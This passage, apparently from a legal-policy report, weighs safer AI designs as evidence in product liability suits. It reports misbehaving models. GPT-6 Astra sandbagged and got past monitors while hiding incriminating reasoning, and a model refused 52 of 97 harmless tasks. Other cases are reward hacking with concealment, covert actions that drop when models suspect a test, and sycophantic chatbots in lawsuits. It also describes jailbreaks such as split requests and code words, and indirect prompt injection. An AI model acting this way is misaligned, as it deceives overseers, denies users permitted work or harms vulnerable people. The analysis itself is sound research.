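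The method also works better than filtering when some documents are not labelled correctly. Once the reserved region specialises in a subject, unlabelled documents on that subject tend to change that region too. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a similar system called GRAM, leaving half the training data unlabelled. On the subjects they were meant to lack, the filtered models performed as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while GRAM with the relevant modules switched off performed as well as one 60% of the way through.

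GRAM has a separate module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, and the developer decides which modules each customer gets. To offer five different combinations, a developer would need five training runs with filtering but only one with GRAM. Roland and colleagues tried it on models with up to 5 billion weights and do not know whether it would work on models as large as frontier models, or still work after the fine-tuning that turns a model into a product. They also warn that some dangerous skills overlap so much with useful ones that no method can separate them cleanly.

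These methods require the developer to plan before pretraining. Jin and colleagues' version, REX, works on existing models built from many small sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. REX adds new experts, moves the hazardous knowledge into them, removes those experts and finishes with a light round of unlearning. The table gives Qwen3.5's scores on the hazardous biology test.

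| Version of the model | Before further fine-tuning | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU unlearning | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts attached, then stripped of them | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| REX, fine-tuned without the new experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8% figure, which applies when the developer fine-tunes the model and removes the experts just before release. The 63% figure is a better guide to what happens when somebody downloads the stripped model and trains it further. It is almost identical to the 62.9% that the model scored between the removal of the experts and the final unlearning. Another of the three models they tested showed the same pattern. Further training seems to have undone the unlearning but not restored the knowledge removed with the experts.

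A detachable module would help a plaintiff answer one of the developer's best objections, that the safer design is less useful, because approved customers would still get the full version. But the evidence is very new, and much of it comes from small models. A plaintiff suing over a model released in 2025 could hardly rely on REX, which Jin and colleagues published in October 2026. The developer of a frontier model released today could reasonably reply that nobody has yet shown the approach working at that scale.

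### Open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. Outside researchers can then study and improve the models. But the developer cannot recall the copies or force anyone to install a corrected version, and users can switch off any filter that runs alongside the model. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, and further training may remove it.

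Lasting precautions are worth more to developers whose models people can download. Suppose a flaw causes $10 million of expected harm a year. If a company runs the model on its own servers and fixes the flaw after three months, the expected harm is $2.5 million. If people keep using flawed downloaded copies for five years, it is $50 million. A precaution that prevented the flaw from the start would be worth twenty times as much to the second developer, if it lasted all five years.

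Unlearning does badly by this measure. A plaintiff who proposed it would have trouble proving causation, because the developer could argue that ordinary fine-tuning would have restored the knowledge anyway. Filtering is a stronger candidate. O'Brien and colleagues designed their experiments for open models and published the models and the filtering code, so even a small developer would struggle to argue that it could not have used the technique. The developer would have a better argument if its model was much larger than the ones they tested or if the harm had nothing to do with biology. Cybersecurity knowledge is probably harder to filter, since knowing how to repair a weakness overlaps with knowing how to exploit it.

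An open-weight developer may also argue that whoever removed the safeguards is to blame. This argument is weak if the removal was foreseeable, and researchers have been publishing evidence for years that people can do it. A plaintiff might go further and claim that the developer should have kept the weights private. A court could regard a model that customers can only rent as a different product, in which case the plaintiff would have to rely on negligence. Even then, the court would have to weigh the value of open research against the danger. Like the question about mileage, this is a broad question of the kind courts tend to avoid.

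### Keeping the reasoning readable

Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another program can read these steps to catch a forbidden plan early or to investigate an accident afterwards. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened.

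The design of the network affects how much of its reasoning appears as text. An ordinary network passes each token through its layers once, so longer reasoning has to go through written steps. A looped network sends its internal results through the same block of layers several times before writing anything, and the work inside the loop leaves no text to read. Kahn reports studies in which looped networks matched standard ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power. OpenAI used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible.

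OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and on some sabotage tasks it got past OpenAI's internal monitors. Gizmodo points out that a year earlier, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile". That paper would make it hard for OpenAI to claim that it had overlooked the risk.

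It is less clear that looping caused the decline. The overview does not attribute the decline to Astra's architecture, and Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to it. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared written reasoning with reasoning that stays inside the network. The hidden reasoning was not always harder to monitor. A specially trained monitor closed the gap on mathematics problems but not on general questions.

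OpenAI also says that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring raised roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol. This is encouraging, but it would be weaker evidence if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, because Astra is also better at keeping incriminating statements out of it.

A plaintiff could easily show that a model that writes out all its reasoning was feasible, because developers were already selling such models. The dispute would be over cost and causation. If looping halves a large developer's computing bill, giving it up could cost far more than any data filter. Readable reasoning also prevents harm only if it is acted on, so the plaintiff would have to prove that a person or program would have read the warning and stopped the model in time. The claim would be strongest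 against a developer that relied on chain-of-thought monitoring as a main safeguard and then weakened it to save money.

Competitors' behaviour could change this calculation. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. If companies agreed on one, a developer that fell below it would find it harder to defend itself in court. Without such a standard, looping may become the industry's custom.

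### Models without goals of their own

A more radical design would give the model no goals. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, leads work on such a system at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. He and his colleagues proposed the system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of it generates theories about what causes the events in its data. Another uses those theories to estimate the probability of each possible answer to a question. The system only returns these probabilities. In LawZero's overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the aim as high intelligence with tight limits on both goals and the means of acting on them.

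Today's language models learn largely by imitating what people write, and so may pick up people's aims and biases. Scientist AI would treat each statement as evidence that somebody made it. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. The system would record that the company said so, and would judge separately, from all the evidence, whether the product is safe. Its training would also give it no reason to prefer answers that push events in a particular direction. Such a system could supervise an ordinary agent by estimating the likely consequences of the agent's proposed actions, such as installing a software patch.

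This design is still mostly a plan. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a long-term programme that would train the main components from scratch and depart from the usual method of building leading models. In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument that the design would be safe, announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Later that month LawZero (2026) accepted computing resources donated by the chipmaker NVIDIA and said these resources would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. Nobody yet knows how much capability the design would sacrifice or how much harm it would prevent. Bengio and his colleagues discuss how such a system might still acquire goals, either by accident or because somebody modified it.

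A plaintiff could not credibly present Scientist AI as a feasible design today, because no expert could show the court a working version that did the job of the defendant's product. The developer could also argue that its customers had bought an agent to carry out tasks, and that a system that only estimates probabilities is a different product. Using Scientist AI only to supervise the agent would answer that objection, since the agent would still do the work, but somebody would first have to build the supervisor. Until then, a plaintiff would do better to point to the simpler programs that developers already use to check what a model reads and writes.

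## Changing the product around the model

Most developers already run safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen what a user sends to the main model and what it writes back. A classifier doesn't change the main model's weights, so a developer can add one after training and update it when a new kind of attack appears. The developer can also restrict what an agent may do, give different customers different features, and change how a chatbot talks, what it remembers and when it ends a conversation.

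### Safeguard classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The developer first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. High-school chemistry is permitted, for example, but purifying restricted chemicals is not. A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes requests and answers on both kinds of subject. The developer also translates and rewords these, and disguises them with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards).

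Two classifiers learn from these examples. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more innocent requests.

Anthropic tested two versions of a safeguard against jailbreaks. It invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would unlock detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more legitimate requests than later versions, so this result is evidence about a stricter system than the one customers could have used.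 The second version, designed for everyday use, refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

Attackers later found two ways around this design. They split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces scattered through computer code, or told the model to answer in code words, such as the names of food flavourings in place of chemicals. A classifier that sees only the answer can fail to recognise the code words. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore had one classifier read the request and the answer together (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026).

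To save money, they then put a much cheaper check, called a probe, in front of it. The probe is a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity, which the model produces anyway. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two scores together determine whether the answer is stopped.

| System | Added computing, compared with the older pair | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
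|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the computing used by the older classifiers, not by the model itself. If the older pair added about as much computing as the 2025 system, the newest version would add less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

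The evidence on safety is encouraging but weaker than the table suggests. Testers found one serious weakness in the newest system in about 198,000 attempts, and two to five in each of the middle two systems, so chance could explain the differences between the three. Expert attackers working outside the reward scheme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort. The reduction in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but when they rebuilt the older design, its rate was only 0.073%. All these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own product.

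OpenAI also screens in two stages. Small, fast classifiers pick out conversations on subjects such as biology and self-harm, and a slower model called Safety Reasoner checks them against a written policy. Staff can rewrite the policy without retraining anything, so OpenAI often starts a launch with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some launches. This figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's because it covers more kinds of harm, including harmful images.

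The difference in cost matters under the Hand test. Suppose a developer spends $500 million a year on computing and wants to prevent a $5 billion harm. Screening that takes 1% of the budget costs $5 million, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of the harm by more than 0.1 percentage points. Screening that takes 16% costs $80 million and has to cut the chance by more than 1.6 points. Refusing legitimate requests adds to the burden. Even so, a developer of a powerful model with no classifier would struggle to defend the omission, since its largest competitors have published their screening methods.

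A classifier also produces a record of what the developer knew. The Miami Herald reports that families of people killed in one of Canada's deadliest mass shootings have sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knew eight months beforehand that the attacker was planning the shooting on ChatGPT and did not warn the police. If a jury believed that, the company's ability to detect the danger would count against it. A developer that buys a classifier should therefore budget for staff to respond to its alarms.

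### Limiting what an agent can do

Classifiers check text, but an agent can do damage with text that looks harmless. Suppose an employer asks its agent to summarise the records of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague. Someone has hidden an instruction in the database telling the agent to email the records to an outside address. The agent receives its instructions and the data it reads as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden instruction. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and the applicants whose records leak are third parties.

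A developer can train a filter to spot such instructions. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one filter, PIGuard, on an agent that used the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped all the standard attacks, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that AutoDojo generated still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL takes a different approach by dividing the agent's work between two models, as described in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted material, and writes a short program setting out the steps. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. It can only fill in blanks in the program, for example by finding Bob's email address in a series of messages.

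Ordinary software then runs the program. It labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels against prewritten rules before each action. A hidden instruction cannot add a step to the program, but it could still change a value the program fills in, such as by replacing Bob's address with the attacker's. The labels and rules are meant to catch such changes.

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in the usual tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it with five models in systems where one agent gives orders to several others. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. All the attacks that got through worked because one agent copied contaminated text into its orders to another, which then treated the text as trustworthy. When the researchers made the agents send orders and data separately, no attack succeeded.

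The benefit varied greatly between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn developers against concluding that their newest models need no such protection, because the test used a fixed set of attacks, and attackers who adapted their methods beat every frontier model in a large separate trial.

CaMeL's main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. The privileged model has to plan before it sees any of the material, so if a document shows that an extra step is needed, the agent cannot add it. In *SecureClaw*'s (2026) comparison, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw's own system completed 59. *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL more than halved the number of ordinary tasks that an agent using GPT-4o-mini could complete, and *Kairos* (2026)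 reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of ordinary tasks. These results may make CaMeL look worse than it is, because all three papers present rival defences and SecureClaw's test required changes to CaMeL's code. Peters-Gill and colleagues found smaller losses with the strongest models they tried, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

A developer facing a design claim would argue that an agent that fails two-thirds of its tasks is no real alternative to the one it sold. The plaintiff would do better to propose a narrower change, such as separating instructions from data only when an agent handles other people's private records or money, or requiring a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo. Nikolaou and colleagues show how software could enforce an approval requirement. Their system checks the agent's whole plan before it acts and can reject, for instance, any plan that would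 disconnect a computer from the network without the security team's approval. However, the system sometimes rejects safe plans too.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL works from outside the model, so a business that only rents a model can add it. The developer can therefore argue that the business should bear part of the fault for not limiting its agent's permissions, since it knew what the agent had access to. This argument would be weaker if the developer itself sold the finished agent.

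### Selling one model with different safeguards

A developer can also keep a dangerous ability in the model and control who gets to use it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

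Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that only certain American organisations can get it for now. OpenAI did something similar that month with GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

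Tiered access, like a detachable module, weakens the objection that a safer design is less useful, and it lets the developer make the public version stricter. But people who don't qualify for the looser version may have harmless requests refused. When Peters-Gill and colleagues gave Fable 5 a set of 97 harmless office tasks, it refused 52 of them. They suspect that the model associated the test environment with hacking, so it may refuse much less in normal use.

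Choosing customers also creates new ways to be careless. If an approved organisation misused Mythos 5.1, or let its password be stolen, the victim would ask how Anthropic had vetted the organisation and whether it had monitored the account. The stricter version would show that Anthropic understood the danger and that a safer design was feasible, although Anthropic could reply that the stricter version was useless for the customer's work. A developer probably gains from tiering overall, because far fewer people can reach the dangerous features, but only if it vets customers carefully.

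### The chatbot suits

Chatbots for the general public have produced most of the litigation so far. Many of the plaintiffs are users or their parents, but some are third parties in the strict sense, including the Canadian families and relatives of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman has also sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT fed her son's delusions before a murder-suicide.

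*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first of these cases to produce an important ruling. Megan Garcia sued in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented personalities. She alleged that the characters passed themselves off as real people and that the company let children use the app without adequate protection. The company argued that the characters' words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She declined to treat the output as speech at that stage, and she treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The defendants, who included Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

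Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT agreed with him too readily, remembered personal details, presented itself as his confidant and kept talking after OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It says ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help and that he broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. No court has yet decided which account is correct.

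Kentucky then sued Character Technologies in 2026, in what Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the first state action against an AI chatbot. The state objects to the app's human-like design. In June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges that ChatGPT is a defective product and names the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports that Florida's attorney general also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings.

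Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT encourages self-harm, reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice. In a press release quoted by RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), Arizona's attorney general blames a "trained tendency toward agreement" that overwhelms the safeguards. The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, particularly for young users. Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) noted the next day that no court had established the allegations.

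OpenAI says it has already improved the product. A spokesman quoted in Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and said that no system is perfect. This defense helps OpenAI more against a demand for new safeguards than against a claim for past injuries.

The states rely heavily on consumer-protection law. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes their central allegation as a mismatch between safety marketing and risky design. Florida makes a similar argument in its complaint, which quotes advertisements that promised parents "always-on teen safety protections" (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). A state making this kind of claim can concentrate on what the company told the public, whereas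 a bereaved family has to prove what caused a particular death. A developer could therefore easily reduce part of its exposure by promising less, but that would not answer the product liability claim or the eight states' claim that ChatGPT is a public nuisance.

### California's SB 1119

California law now requires companies to address many of the complaints about chatbots. An earlier law, SB 243, required chatbot companies to respond to suicidal messages and to remind minors to take breaks (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, goes much further for companion chatbots used by children. The governor approved it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. The right-hand column summarises the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

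| Feature | What suits allege | Duty towards users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The chatbot agrees with users even when they are deluded or suicidal | Take reasonable measures against excessive praise |
| Memory | Remembered details make users feel understood and keep them attached | Keep memory of past conversations off unless a parent turns it on, with looser rules from age 16 |
| Human-like manner | The chatbot poses as a person, friend or lover | Take reasonable measures against claims to be human or conscious, and against simulated romance |
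| Weak age checks | Children get a product meant for adults | Determine each user's age, or give everyone the children's protections |
| Failure to break off | Conversations continue after signs of suicidal planning | Refer the child to crisis services, and limit use by default to one hour at a time and two hours a day |

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must also assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Larger companies need independent audits. For chatbots already on the market, the first audit is due by 1 January 2029.

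Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If one negligent default setting affected 100,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. A child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parent, can also sue over violations of the main design duties. A stranger injured by a chatbot user cannot sue under this law. Complying with it does not protect a company from ordinary tort claims, because the new duties add to existing ones.

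SB 1119 will probably make design cases easier for plaintiffs to argue. They will be able to cite a list of safer settings that a legislature considered feasible, and the company will have had to document its own view of the risks.

### What the companies changed

The two most frequently sued companies changed their products without waiting for a judgment. Character Technologies introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, two months after Garcia sued. In November 2025 it stopped offering open-ended conversations to anyone under 18.

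OpenAI withdrew an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o in spring 2025, before the Raines sued. It launched parental controls in September 2025, a month after their suit. In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* (2026). Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, has questioned whether those protections work as intended.

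The timing suggests that the suits mattered, but the companies also faced bad publicity, investigations and new laws. In December 2025, for instance, 42 attorneys general wrote to the main AI companies to demand stronger safeguards and more testing. (Courts restrict the use of later repairs as evidence of earlier fault, so a company has less reason to put off a repair while a suit is pending.)

Little is known about whether the changes prevented injuries. The clearest figure is from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 responded as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. This is a real improvement if the test was fair, but OpenAI designed the test itself and graded it automatically. The test also measured the chatbot's replies, not what happened to users. Character's ban on teenagers should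 have a larger effect on its own app if its age checks work, though teenagers may move to another service.

### Would ending the conversation have helped?

Of the five features in the table, the failure to end a chat most clearly shows how a court might apply the alternative-design test, because plaintiffs have already described a safer design. In seven suits filed in California in November 2025, they ask for ChatGPT to end a chat when self-harm comes up and to alert an emergency contact when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ConsumerAffairs reports.

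OpenAI would struggle to argue that this was technically impossible. Developers already use classifiers that stop answers about weapons partway through, and OpenAI already screens conversations for self-harm. The extra computing might cost very little.

The drawbacks would mostly affect users. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 conversations involve a real danger of suicide, and that a classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the rest by mistake. It would end 1,089 conversations, 999 of which involve no such danger. The people cut off by mistake might include a student writing about a novel, a nurse with a question about a patient, or someone grieving for a friend. Some of the 90 people in real danger might also be worse off if the chatbot suddenly refused to talk to them.

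SB 1119 does not require companies to end these conversations. They must refer a child to crisis services, and if they find a credible and imminent threat, they must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a helpline. OpenAI could cite this as evidence that lawmakers preferred a gentler design. The plaintiffs could answer that even this design does more than list telephone numbers, since it can involve another person.

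The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the safer version would probably have prevented the death. A determined user can get around safeguards by opening a new chat, claiming to be writing a story or switching to another company's chatbot. OpenAI says in its defence that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If that is true, another referral was unlikely to save him. But it would also suggest that OpenAI had many opportunities to do something stronger. An alert to his parents would probably have had a better chance of preventing his death than closing the chat, because they could have acted on it.

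Ending the chat is an even weaker remedy for the victims of a shooting. The attacker would have received no further advice from ChatGPT, but would still have had the plan and the gun. The victims' relatives have a stronger causation argument if they can show that a warning to the police would have led to an arrest or the removal of the weapon. Such a claim would concern what the company did with its knowledge, which fits negligence better than design defect.

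## Paying for alignment and interpretability research

A developer can fund alignment research, as well as interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings to learn why it acts as it does. Unlike buying a classifier, which gives the developer a working filter, funding research produces only knowledge, and only if the research succeeds. The results don't prevent any harm until engineers build them into a product or managers use them to decide against a release, which may take years.

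Many of the precautions described so far began as research. For example, the probe that lets Anthropic's newest classifiers run with so little compute uses a technique that interpretability researchers developed. But once a technique is public, other developers can use it without having paid to develop it.

### Why liability may buy too little research

Suppose a research project costs $40 million and has an even chance of success. If it succeeds, it will cut each of five developers' expected damages by $50 million. Each developer expects to save $25 million, so none has a reason to pay for the project alone, even though together they expect to save $125 million. Even if courts made every developer pay for all the harm it caused, nobody would start this project unless the developers cooperated or someone else contributed.

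The example assumes that rivals get the results for free, as they sometimes do. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, published both their filtered models and the code for the filter. But companies can keep their methods secret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information was confidential and could accelerate other developers. The evidence concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and a company may be more willing to share a safety method. Secrecy would give a developer more reason to pay for safety research, but the public would gain less from the research because rivals' models would remain just as dangerous.

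Even if the results spread, the developer that paid for them can use them first. It knows the details of its own models, and it may be able to release a product that its rivals can't yet make safe. In the example, the project has an even chance of giving one developer a head start, so that developer would break even if the head start were worth $30 million in extra profit. Some research also improves the product directly, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is safer and easier to sell.

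This motive is weakest for faults that customers don't notice. A business that rents a coding agent will soon complain if the agent ignores its instructions, but has less reason to complain if the agent occasionally probes a stranger's computer while finishing the job on time. Research on harm to third parties therefore depends more on liability than research on product quality does.

Delay weakens the incentive further. If a company discounts future money at 10% a year, a $50 million saving five years from now is worth only $31 million today. The company will also ignore any harm it doesn't expect to pay for, either because victims couldn't prove causation or because the damages would bankrupt it.

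A company's charter can require its directors to consider more than shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance those interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This makes it easier for the directors to justify research that also helps competitors. But the duty does not specify how much to spend, and Delaware law does not let injured third parties enforce it.

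### Ways to share the cost

If the five developers set up a joint research body, each would pay $8 million for an expected saving of $25 million. But a developer that stayed out would still get the published results. The project would still be worthwhile for the other four at $10 million each, so every developer has a reason to let the others pay. Agreement is much easier among a few frontier developers than it would be among a thousand small firms, and even two of them could fund the project for $20 million each and expect to come out ahead.

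Competing AI developers can cooperate on a modest scale. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. That would cover a quarter of the project in the example, and is a small fraction of what the same companies spend on computing.

The government could instead make every developer contribute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that each company devote a minimum share of its computing to safety. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the allocation. They would not try to classify research as safety or capability work, because the difference is often hard to tell. Companies would have to publish all the code and outputs from the computing they counted as safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that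 used this computing to improve its products would then help its rivals, and outsiders could spot the worst abuses. The government would adjust the minimum as models became more capable.

Compulsory publication deals well with free riding, since every company pays and gets the results. But it only measures what companies put in, so a developer could meet the minimum with unambitious projects and keep its best researchers on other work. Publishing would also end the developer's head start, which was one of its private reasons to do the research well.

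A subsidy could preserve the head start. In the example, one developer would go ahead if it received a grant of just over $15 million. Officials would have to judge which projects deserved the money and whether the company would have done them anyway. Taxpayers may also object to subsidising a company as rich as Anthropic, which had $112.4 billion in cash in June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Grants to universities and nonprofits would avoid that objection, but their researchers often lack access to the most capable models.

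### Finding a fault that researchers planted

It is hard to tell whether an interpretability method works if nobody knows what is wrong with the model. Researchers at Anthropic therefore built a model with a known fault and asked others to find it (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

During training, an automated scorer called a reward model often grades a language model's answers. The researchers trained their model to seek high scores even when the scorer was wrong. They first trained it on documents describing odd biases that such scorers supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also exploited biases that it had read about but had not been rewarded for exploiting. The researchers also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

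Four teams then had up to three days to work out what was wrong. The three that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into pieces a person can often recognise as concepts. They also searched the training data and questioned the model, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone.

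The exercise is a good argument for giving auditors more than chat access to a model, but it is weaker evidence that they would find a fault nobody had planted. The teams knew the model had a hidden objective, and the training documents openly described the scorer's quirks. A real auditor might spend the same three days on a model that has no such fault, or on one whose fault left no obvious trace in its training data.

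### Training away real faults

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which already showed this behaviour, to recall written rules against it and reason about those rules before acting.

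The researchers then ran 26 tests that differed from the training material and contained more than 180 scenarios. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, though a few serious failures remained.

Part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. After training, the models stated more often that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that this belief made them behave better. The percentages also can't be used to estimate how often a model will misbehave when working for customers, because the researchers chose scenarios likely to provoke covert action. An agent doing routine work might misbehave much less often than 0.4% of the time, or more often if it did not suspect a test.

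This result still matters to a developer's legal position because it concerns a fault in commercial models, and a plaintiff can point to a specific method that the developer could have tried. The plaintiff's expert could run the method on the model that caused the harm and see whether the behaviour went away.

### Automated researchers

Research may also become much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to invent training methods that would correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery, inventing facts and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents worked on small open models, with about 2 to 7 billion weights, whose faults had not been planted for the experiment.

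Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tackled each problem in parallel. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A separate monitor checked the code, and the agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, shared its score with the others and tried again. The agents continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

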